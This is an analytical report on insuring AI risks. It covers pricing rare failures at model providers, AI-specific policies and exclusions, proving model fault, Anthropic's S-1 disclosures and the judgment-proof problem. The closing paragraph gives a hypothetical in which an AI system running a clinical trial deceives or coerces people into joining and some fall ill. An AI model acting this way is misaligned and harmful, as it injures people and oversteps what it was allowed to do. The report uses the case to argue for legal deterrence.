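Insurers cannot derive that probability from past experience. Three large providers have operated for four years without a catastrophic insured loss, which amounts to only twelve provider-years. Even if the risk had stayed constant, that record would be consistent with an annual probability as high as 22% per provider, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the probability is below 0.2%, insurers would need about 1,500 provider-years without an event, or 500 years with three providers.

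The alternative is to model causes. Suppose a provider releases two faulty updates a year, one in 20 goes unnoticed for a month, and one in 50 of those causes serious losses at half of all deployers. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.2% chance of such losses each year. Engineers could investigate each figure separately, which is easier than guessing the overall probability. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.007% to 5.4%.

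This uncertainty has little effect on the premium if the insurer holds enough capital to pay for the event in full. Raising the event's yearly chance from 0.1% to 1% increases the premium only from about $49,000 to $53,000, because most of the premium pays for capital. Raising the share of deployers hit from 5% to 100% increases it from $13,100 to $90,000. Better data on who depends on which model, and for what, would therefore make the price more accurate than a better estimate of how often providers fail would. The probability matters more when many risks share the capital, and a great deal when an insurer relies on the 1-in-200 standard.

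### What nuclear insurers managed with little data

Insurers have priced rare disasters before with little experience of them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives nuclear power as the best example. A 1981 study found that US nuclear insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

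The nuclear insurers employed engineers to inspect each reactor and adjusted premiums according to their findings, rather than waiting for accident data. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers of AI catastrophes to work similarly, by modeling causes and closely monitoring a few AI developers.

The example is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because premiums pay for capital and uncertainty as well as expected losses. A probability inferred from them can therefore be too high. The $50,000 premium in the example would imply a 5% chance of a loss, when the insurer expected 1%. The nuclear insurers may have been more cautious than well informed, although caution served them well. Policy limits also protected them from the worst losses. The maximum cover they offer has not grown substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

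Nuclear insurers also had a risk that was easier to estimate. They needed the chance of an accident at one reactor, and a fleet of 70 reactors adds 70 reactor-years of experience every year, while three AI providers add only three provider-years. Reactors change slowly, whereas an AI provider may replace its main model several times between an inspection and the end of a one-year policy.

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well, because their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. This evidence is weaker, since most of NotPetya's insured loss fell on property policies, and the low cyber claims mainly show that other insurers paid.

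Across nuclear power, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, Trout finds that insurers price risks competently, even with poor data, when they know they hold them, and fail badly when they don't. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption cover, partly because many wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers had not foreseen that remote work would make their customers easier to attack. Insurers that sell AI cover now know well that a provider event is possible. Underwriters of professional liability and directors' policies, who hold much of the silent exposure, may be much less aware of it.

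## AI insurance policies since 2025: what they cover, cap and exclude

Some recent policies cover single AI mistakes and contain only a narrow exclusion for extreme losses from provider events. But the exclusions that US insurers have filed most widely remove cover for single mistakes too. Many other policies still do not mention AI, so their insurers may have to pay for either kind of loss.

### Policies written for AI

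Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The underwriter and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one AI system, and Munich Re pays if the system misses that target, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Munich Re backs a company's guarantee to its clients about how well an AI system will perform. Suppose a software firm promises that its program will catch 95% of forged invoices and that it will compensate clients if the program catches fewer. If the program catches only 91%, the firm owes its clients money and Munich Re reimburses the firm. Nobody has to show that the firm was careless, or even find out why the program fell short.

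A provider event could also set off this kind of trigger. If the program ran on a foundation model and a faulty update caused the drop, the measured rate would be just as low. The contracts may exclude such events, but Leung and colleagues worked from Munich Re's public materials and did not examine the contracts. Those materials suggest that Munich Re controls accumulation in three ways: it limits what it pays under each guarantee, charges by volume so that premiums grow with use, and requires regular reports. The reports could show several customers' systems getting worse together, which would help with a slow decline but not with a sudden fault.

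aiSure's history since 2018 offers limited reassurance about correlated losses from shared foundation models. Almost no business software ran on a foundation model in 2018, so the early guarantees covered systems with little in common. Munich Re also does not publish aiSure's losses.

Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell liability policies, which pay when an AI failure leads to a claim against the customer. Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies while other insurers bear the losses. Its backers at Lloyd's are Chaucer and Axis Capital. Its policy, launched in April 2025, covers hallucinations, inaccuracies, underperformance and some regulatory violations. AIUC announced itself in July 2025, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead author who works there. AIUC covers failures of AI agents, including hallucinations,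 data leaks and infringement of intellectual property, and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

| Product | What triggers payment | Published limit per customer | Main controls on accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Measured performance below an agreed level | No figure; medium-sized, according to Leung and colleagues | Limit on each guarantee, pricing by volume, regular reports |
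| Armilla | A claim arising from a model's error or an agent's failure | $25 million | Policy limit |
| AIUC | A claim arising from an agent's failure | $50 million | Policy limit, audit |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breach of the EU's AI Act | No separate figure | No cover for users of outside services such as ChatGPT |

AXA XL covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models. This restriction is the most effective control in the table because it avoids most of the exposure to shared models, but it is also the least useful to deployers. CSIS points out that the companies AXA XL turns away are those most likely to need cover.

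Outside this specialist market, a few insurers have begun to write AI into ordinary policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes similar changes at some other British insurers.

Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently manage accumulation from AI through exclusions and through limits in the tens of millions of dollars. They call both methods blunt but effective. But each limit caps the loss from only one customer. A thousand policies at AIUC's maximum would add up to $50 billion, the level above which Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover. The total is small today mainly because few companies have bought such policies, and it will grow as more are sold.

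### One large loss or ten thousand linked ones

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon made the best-known argument for treating AI providers' errors differently from other losses. As The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarizes it, the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one provider's error.

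The number of claims cannot be the whole problem, because 1,000 claims of $400,000 or 10,000 claims of $40,000 cost the same as one claim of $400 million. The argument holds only if each claim is large. At $5 million each, 1,000 claims would cost $5 billion and 10,000 would cost $50 billion.

Insurability also depends on what insurers know in advance. A company that wants $400 million of cover usually buys it in layers from many insurers. If 20 of them each take $20 million, each knows the most it could lose. But after an incident at a model provider, the same 20 insurers might find that they had each covered hundreds of the affected businesses, some under cyber policies and others under professional liability, and that nobody had added up the limits.

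Kalinich's contrast therefore applies best to silent coverage. An insurer that expressly sold 1,000 AI policies with limits of $400,000 would have accepted the same maximum loss as one that sold a single $400 million policy, and it could hold capital accordingly. (Kalinich also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, so their agreement about accumulation is not independent confirmation.)

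### Exclusions that remove every AI loss

Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data firm Verisk. Its new AI exclusions, dated January 2026, apply to commercial general liability insurance. This basic policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits what the policy calls "personal and advertising injury," a set of other wrongs that includes libel.

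Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three exclusion forms for general liability policies. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The forms are optional, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so each insurer decides whether to add them.

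CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. A model that can write text seems to qualify even if a business uses it only to sort emails.

The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusion in CG 40 47 because it requires only a connection between the AI and the loss. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is one of several causes. If a builder asks a chatbot how much weight a balcony can bear, an engineer approves the wrong answer, and the balcony collapses, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to the whole claim, even though a human check also failed. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the similar case of a contractor who uses AI for a single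 estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

These forms apply whether or not anyone else suffered the same loss, so they treat an isolated mistake and a provider event alike. CG 40 47 would exclude fewer of the losses from a provider event than the attention it has received suggests. Most of the likely losses, such as bad financial advice, invented court cases and lost profits, involve neither injury nor property damage and would fall under professional liability or cyber policies. The main exceptions are injuries to people, for example from medical advice, and libel by a model. An insurer could therefore add CG 40 47 to every general liability policy it sells and still owe most of the claims from a faulty model under its other policies.

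W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion applies to professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies, which the standard forms do not address. Fiduciary liability covers people who manage money for others, such as pension trustees. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) describes the wording as barring claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Jones Day (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would probably include a spam filter. The exclusion also applies if a customer fails to notice that material from someone else came from an AI system.

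The word "alleged" makes Berkley's exclusion unusually strict. CSIS argues that Berkley could refuse a claim if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved, however weakly. The defendant's coverage could then depend on how the plaintiff worded the lawsuit. But plaintiffs want to be paid, so one who knew about the exclusion would have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint.

Courts may also read the wording more narrowly than Berkley intended, as they did with the war exclusions in Merck's policies after NotPetya. There is no leading case on AI exclusions yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects the first such cases to concern professional and directors' liability.

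Some insurers exclude AI because its ordinary errors seem too common. Leung and colleagues found that some professional liability policies for architects and engineers exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. The exclusions cite research showing that AI models hallucinate at rates from 20% to 88%. Those rates come from older models, but they concern frequent individual mistakes, the kind of loss that insurers are supposedly willing to cover.

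An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, but it has also said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Great American also filed one, and Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* lists the company among the top filers of new policy forms in early 2026. Great American does not appear to have said publicly when it would use the exclusion.

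An insurer can get an exclusion approved at little cost and wait to add it until policies come up for renewal. It therefore has good reason to keep covering AI while claims are few and to stop soon after the first large loss. Most business policies last a year, so after a serious event at a model provider, insurers could remove AI cover from much of the market within twelve months, including cover for ordinary errors that the event had not made more likely.

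### Exclusions that remove only shared losses

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chubb had agreed to cover some AI risks while excluding "widespread" incidents, such as a fault in a model that harms many customers at once. Chubb had already made a similar distinction in cyber insurance, where it can set separate limits and deductibles for widespread events.

Chubb's approach depends on how many businesses an incident affects. Trout and colleagues recommend wording that depends instead on where the fault lies, excluding losses from failures of upstream foundation models.

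| Wording | One deployer's isolated AI error | The same error at thousands of deployers after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | No cover for injury, property damage or libel | No cover for injury, property damage or libel |
| CG 40 48 | No cover for libel and similar wrongs | No cover for libel and similar wrongs |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | No cover | No cover |
| Exclusion of upstream model failures | Cover, unless the insurer shows that the model was at fault | No cover, if the insurer shows that the model was at fault |
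| Exclusion of widespread events | Cover | No cover, if enough other businesses were affected |

Only the last two policy wordings fit the claim that insurers cover ordinary errors but exclude extreme losses, and both are hard to apply.

Trout and colleagues give hallucinations, outages and systemic defects as examples of upstream failures. But every hallucination comes from a model, so an insurer that read the exclusion literally could refuse the claims its AI policy was meant to cover. The wording needs to distinguish a defect that affects everyone who uses the model from an error caused by how one deployer used it.

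A test based on the number of affected businesses avoids that difficulty. For an outage, the provider's public records would usually show that many customers had lost service. For a fault in the model's answers, the insurer would need to know about losses at businesses it does not insure, and some of those losses might not appear for years. An insurer could pay one deployer for an apparently isolated error, then refuse another deployer's claim for the same loss a year later because the pattern had become clear.

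### Proving that the model was at fault

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to prepare tax returns, and 60 clients sue because the agent applied an outdated rate to their returns. The firm's professional liability policy covers AI errors but excludes upstream model failures.

The model may have started ignoring the documents it receives after an update, which would be the provider's fault. But the firm may also have told the agent to use an old table, its software may have retrieved the wrong document, or an employee may have approved the returns without reading them. Because the insurer is relying on an exclusion, it has to prove which of these happened. An investigator could proceed as follows:

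1. Collect the records of each return, including the instructions, the documents the agent used, the version of the model and every action the agent took.
2. Run the same task again on the same version many times, because a model can answer differently each time.
3. Repeat the task without the firm's instructions and software, to see whether the model makes the error by itself.
4. Repeat it on the previous version of the model, to see whether an update introduced the error.

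The firm's full system might make the error in 40 of 200 runs. If the model alone makes it in 38 of 200, and the firm's system made it in only 2 of 200 with the previous version of the model, the evidence strongly suggests that the provider caused the error. If the model alone makes it in only 2 of 200, the firm's own set-up is the more likely cause and the insurer should pay.

The cases in between are difficult, and the wording of an exclusion could decide who pays for a large share of AI claims. If the model alone makes the error in 15 runs, it accounts for at most 15 of the 40 errors, or 38%. An insurer required to show that the model was more likely than not the cause would fail, but one whose exclusion applied to any loss "arising out of" an upstream failure might succeed on the same evidence.

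The second step may also be impossible, because the provider may have retired the version by the time a client sues. The first step depends on the deployer, which has little reason to keep records that could help its insurer refuse a claim. Missing records usually favor the deployer, so insurers need to make record-keeping a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask about version control, monitoring tools and test records before selling a policy, and note that some standards already require quarterly technical tests.

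Regular tests would give the insurer a baseline from before the fault, but small changes are hard to detect. An insurer would need about 280 test questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5%, at the 5% significance level, and about 7,700 to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A 50% increase in errors across thousands of deployers could therefore be very expensive and still go undetected in an ordinary quarterly test.

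The exclusion is thus easiest to enforce for outages and obvious faults, but insurers could afford most outages anyway because outages tend to be short. It would be harder to enforce against a slight fault that affects many businesses, so insurers would probably end up paying for some of the accumulated losses they had meant to exclude. Deployers could not count on being paid, though, since they might have to go to court first.

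A related dispute arises over how many losses there were. Policies often contain aggregation clauses, which combine connected claims into one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. In the accounting example, suppose the policy pays up to $1 million per loss and $5 million per year, and the firm bears the first $100,000 of each loss:

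| What each of the 60 clients claims | Insurer pays if this is one loss | Insurer pays if these are 60 losses |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $50,000 | $1 million | Nothing |

Neither the insurer nor the customer can know in advance whether it will prefer related claims to count as one loss or several. The usual tests of whether claims belong together, such as closeness in time and place, help little when one model makes the same mistake in different cities over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify how to group claims, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. Such a clause limits what an insurer pays to one customer, but not its total payout when the same dataset causes losses at a thousand others.

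### The market in one table

Leung and colleagues mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives the broadest view of the market. Of the 461 combinations with a public position, they coded 243 as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

| Product or exclusion | Threats covered expressly | Threats excluded |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | 44 | – |
| Coalition's AI addition to its cyber policy | 41 | – |
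| Armilla | 30 | – |
| Munich Re aiSure | 12 | – |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | – | 39 |
| Exclusions for architects and engineers | – | 33 |
| Verisk's standard forms | – | 3 |

The matrix supports both halves of the claim about ordinary errors. Eight products expressly cover hallucination and nine cover infringement of intellectual property, but none expressly covers dependence on a few providers. AIUC, the Lloyd's insurer Apollo and standard cyber policies do not mention this dependence, so their customers could still try to claim after a provider event.

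The matrix is based on public statements, so it doesn't show what insurers would pay. The researchers took product pages at face value but coded Verisk's forms much more cautiously, and they acknowledge that the forms could exclude far more than three threats. The selection of products also affects the results, since 14 of the 26 are policies or additions written for AI and only six are ordinary kinds of insurance that most businesses hold. The matrix also gives a product with a handful of customers the same weight as one with thousands, so it cannot show how much of the economy's AI risk is insured.

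A very different table, which the Geneva Association's study of generative AI adapted from work by Aon, compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of corporate insurance. By CSIS's count, it marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those combinations were never covered. Patent infringement, for example, generally requires a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved. CSIS therefore goes too far in treating the table as a sign that insurers are retreating. The two tables are compatible if AI cover exists mainly in products that few businesses have bought.

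### How much cover is still silent

In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. No later figure has been found, but reports from the autumn suggest that silent coverage is still the norm. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not address AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits when they are concerned about that risk.

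The best count of exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

The total overstates the number of separate forms, because an insurer that files one form in 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records. About 82 forms, each filed in all 50, would produce the whole total. This is consistent with CSIS's figure of more than 60 insurers filing AI exclusions in 2026. A record in force also means only that an insurer may use the exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. But the count leaves out insurers that do not have to file their wording with state regulators, so exclusions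 may be more widespread than the filings suggest.

Regulators have rarely refused requests to exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by The Information that regulators approved over 80% of them. Big I reports a much lower approval rate for filings in early 2026, just over 41%, but a refusal rate below 1%. Most of the remaining filings were probably still undecided.

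Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents. Its current definition does not distinguish agents from simpler systems that only produce text.

Insurers know little about the AI exposure they still hold. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks." A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI. Insurers also have few claims to learn from. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

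Insurers have not priced extreme losses into their premiums, but they are still partly exposed to them. If an event at a model provider had caused widespread losses in late 2026, many deployers would have claimed under professional liability and cyber policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Courts would have decided some of those claims, and insurers would have paid part of the loss.

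### A sound start or a lasting gap

Low limits are a reasonable way to begin because they let an insurer enter a new market with a known maximum loss for each customer, then raise the limits as it learns. Cyber insurance started with narrow cover and very low limits in the late 1990s, and CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years to become a mainstream product. But a limit of $50 million is one or two orders of magnitude below what Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need. They believe that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and wording, which is an ambitious goal and one from which AIUC would profit.

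Exclusions of shared losses are defensible for the same reason, but they are more likely to last than low limits. An insurer with a low limit still pays part of each loss and learns what it costs, while one that excludes provider events receives few claims from them and learns much less. After ten years of claims for isolated hallucinations, it would be good at pricing those but would know very little about how often a provider releases a seriously faulty update. Cyber insurers still exclude war and failures of critical infrastructure, even though the rest of their market has matured.

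A low limit that applies only to provider events would avoid much of this problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers, such a limit cut the premium from $50,000 to about $13,000 without reducing cover for ordinary errors. Some insurers already cap AI losses at a small part of a policy's overall limit, but a cap on every AI loss also reduces cover for ordinary errors, which insurers can pool.

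The broad exclusions are the hardest to justify as a first step. Verisk's Lam argues that without exclusions some underwriters would refuse to insure a business at all, and they indeed cannot price a risk they never meant to accept. Trout and colleagues also regard the end of silent coverage as healthy, but they describe exclusions as a market exit with no clear path back. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, objects on more practical grounds that where AI is simply part of how a business works, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, but the balcony example supports his objection.

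Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects businesses that lose cover to buy it back in separate policies. This happened with cyber risk, for which specialist insurance was already on sale when general liability insurers began to exclude it. It may happen with AI for large companies, whose risk managers read every new policy form. Small contractors are less well placed, and Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the AI cover they are losing.

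The gap could also include mistakes that businesses have already made. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the error happened earlier. If an AI system makes a mistake in 2026, the deployer's insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027 and a client sues in 2028, the deployer may have no cover, even though it was insured when the mistake happened.

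## Anthropic's prospectus and the losses no policy reaches

A deployer whose insurer refuses to cover losses from a faulty model may seek the money from the model's provider. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that its own insurance might be far too small for an extreme loss. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public.

### What Anthropic disclosed

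Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate ..." (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also doubted that insurers had the expertise. More capital would not fix a lack of expertise. Anthropic also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

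These statements concern the insurance Anthropic buys for itself, so its insurers face a possibly enormous loss from one customer rather than the thousands of linked claims that deployers' insurers face.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has also given customers uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's loss. AI providers' standard terms usually include one for claims that a model or its output infringes intellectual property. The same terms limit most other liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If Anthropic's indemnities follow this pattern, they would help a deployer accused of copying an image but not one whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Under such a cap, a clinic that pays $200,000 a year for a model and owes its patients $5 million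 could recover about 4% of its loss.

When an indemnity applies, it moves accumulation risk from deployers' insurers to the provider. Suppose a court rules that a model's output infringes copyright, and rights holders sue 20,000 deployers for $500,000 each. The provider would owe $10 billion, and as long as it could pay, the deployers and their insurers would owe nothing.

A copyright settlement is the only large loss in the disclosures that has already happened. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) describes a lawsuit by authors over millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded. The company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the first payment of $450 million on August 19, 2026. The second is due by September 25, 2027, or earlier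 if the company raises enough new money.

The shortfall is weak evidence that insurers lack capacity. Many liability policies exclude infringement or deliberate acts, so the insurers may have objected to the kind of loss rather than its size. The amount they paid does not appear to be public. The settlement was also not a provider event, because it arose from how Anthropic obtained its training data and no customer lost anything.

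### What a risk factor is evidence of

US securities rules require a company to describe the material risks of buying its shares. If it leaves one out and the shares fall, investors can sue, and under the Securities Act of 1933 the company can be liable even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. An unnecessary warning has almost no downside, so companies warn about many risks, and the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely any of them is. Anthropic's risk factors are 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to figures in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

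The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information in it is incomplete and may change, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy.

The insurance warning is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's executives and lawyers think a loss could exceed their cover and that investors would want to know. They have tried to buy insurance, so they know what the market offers them. But the warning contains no probability or dollar figure, and it does not show that insurers have refused to cover any particular risk. It is also true almost by definition, because a large enough catastrophe would exceed reinsurers' $700–800 billion of capital.

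Some coverage went further than Anthropic did. The summary of Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, presents the potential risks as bigger than the insurance industry, omitting the prospectus's "potentially" and "may".

A prospectus is written for potential shareholders, who can lose only what they invest. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus setting out the risks to everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company can therefore have a motive to warn too much about legal risks while also having one to say too little about the worst risks.

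Insurers' public response has been mild. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal." Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* suggests a larger effect, but no insurer is known to have changed its prices or policy wording because of the filing. Insurers had little reason to react, since brokers had been warning them about the same losses for a year.

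The filing may matter more in court. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, expects litigants to cite the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A victim could use it to argue that Anthropic foresaw the harm, and an insurer could use it to argue that a customer knew of a danger and did not disclose it. Neither argument would be conclusive, because a general warning about AI does not prove that anyone knew of a particular defect.

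### How AI companies insure themselves

OpenAI's position is less well documented. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* adds that another person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it already faced. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said of model providers generally that "we don't yet have enough capacity."

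Both companies considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to the same reporting. OpenAI had also discussed a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself, but had not set one up.

A captive leaves a loss with the same shareholders, because they own both the business and its insurer. It can still help victims, because a provider that puts $5 billion into a captive can no longer spend that money on computers, and the captive can buy reinsurance directly. A mutual insurer owned by several developers would spread losses more widely, but only among companies exposed to many of the same risks.

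CSIS argues that many, perhaps most, businesses effectively cannot do anything that nobody will insure, because customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. AI providers are an exception. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers evidently did not insist on insurance that would cover a catastrophe. They may have reasoned, correctly, that a company with so much cash could pay ordinary claims itself.

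### Following a trillion-dollar loss upward

Suppose 100,000 deployers use agents that run on one model, and a fault in the model causes $10 million of harm to each deployer's clients, or $1 trillion in total. The clients' claims would pass through several layers.

1. The deployers' policies pay first. If half the deployers have cover that applies, with a limit of $1 million each, their insurers pay $50 billion, roughly the ceiling that Trout and colleagues expect for private cover.
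2. The deployers then pay from their own assets until they go bankrupt. If they can pay $1 million each on average, this adds $100 billion.
3. The provider's indemnity adds no money of its own. It only gives deployers or their clients a claim on the provider, if it covers this kind of loss at all.
4. The provider's liability insurance pays up to its limit, say $500 million.
5. The provider pays from its own assets, and it goes bankrupt too.

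Anthropic is a useful example of the last step. It has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Those commitments could reduce what victims recover, because a bankrupt company's suppliers can claim damages for broken contracts. After lenders with collateral are paid, ordinary creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. Mills notes that if Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also trigger defaults on other agreements, so the bills might all come due at once.

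If suppliers could resell half of the computing, they would claim about $400 billion. The victims would still be owed about $850 billion. Claims would total $1.25 trillion against $131 billion of assets, so each group would receive about 10 cents on the dollar.

| Who pays the victims | Amount | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers' insurers | $50 billion | Exclusions and policy limits |
| Deployers | $100 billion | Bankruptcy |
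| The provider's insurers | $0.5 billion | Policy limit |
| The provider | $89 billion | Bankruptcy, and sharing with suppliers |
| Nobody, unless the state steps in | About $760 billion | Political decisions |

All of these amounts are illustrative except the provider's cash and commitments. In a normal year, a provider's shares may be worth far more than its cash, but investors would be very unlikely to buy new shares to fund a trillion-dollar judgment. The provider's insurance is the most surprising entry because it is so small that doubling it would make no visible difference to victims.

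The government might step in to cover the losses in the last row. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and to the families of the dead. Nobody had paid a premium for that protection. US statutes now fix some of the government's role in advance for nuclear accidents and terrorism, but a government facing hundreds of billions of dollars in unpaid AI losses would have to improvise. It could compensate victims, rescue the provider because too many businesses depended on it, or do neither.

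The expectation of a rescue is worth money even if no law promises one. If the yearly chance of this event is 1 in 1,000 and the government would pay half the amount in the last row, taxpayers are providing cover with an expected cost of about $380 million a year and collecting nothing for it. That cost does not appear in any insurer's accounts, and probably not in any government budget.

### The judgment-proof problem

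A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for.

If a provider with $100 billion of assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The provider can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

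Suppose a safety program would halve the chance of the catastrophe at a cost of $300 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But it would reduce the provider's expected liability by only $50 million, so a provider that considered only that liability would turn it down.

A richer company has a stronger incentive. One with $500 billion of assets would bear half the expected harm and save $250 million from the same program, which is still slightly less than the program costs. Companies also have reasons besides liability to be careful. Executives may fear for their reputations, regulators may shut the company down, and its staff might be among the victims.

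Voluntary insurance does little to fix the problem. If the provider bought $100 billion of cover, the catastrophe would still leave $900 billion of unpaid claims and bankrupt the company. Even $900 billion of cover would not prevent bankruptcy. Only the last $100 billion would protect shareholders, and they would have to pay for the first $900 billion to get it. A rational provider buys enough insurance for losses it could survive, which is consistent with the small policies that AI companies appear to hold.

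### Weil's proposals

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that if a company could not pay after a catastrophe, courts should make it pay earlier, when it causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost.

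Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. Their injuries are limited, and a court can compensate them. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system willing to harm people for its goals, without knowing that this would first come to light through a limited harm rather than a catastrophe. Weil would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injuries, which are all that ordinary damages cover.

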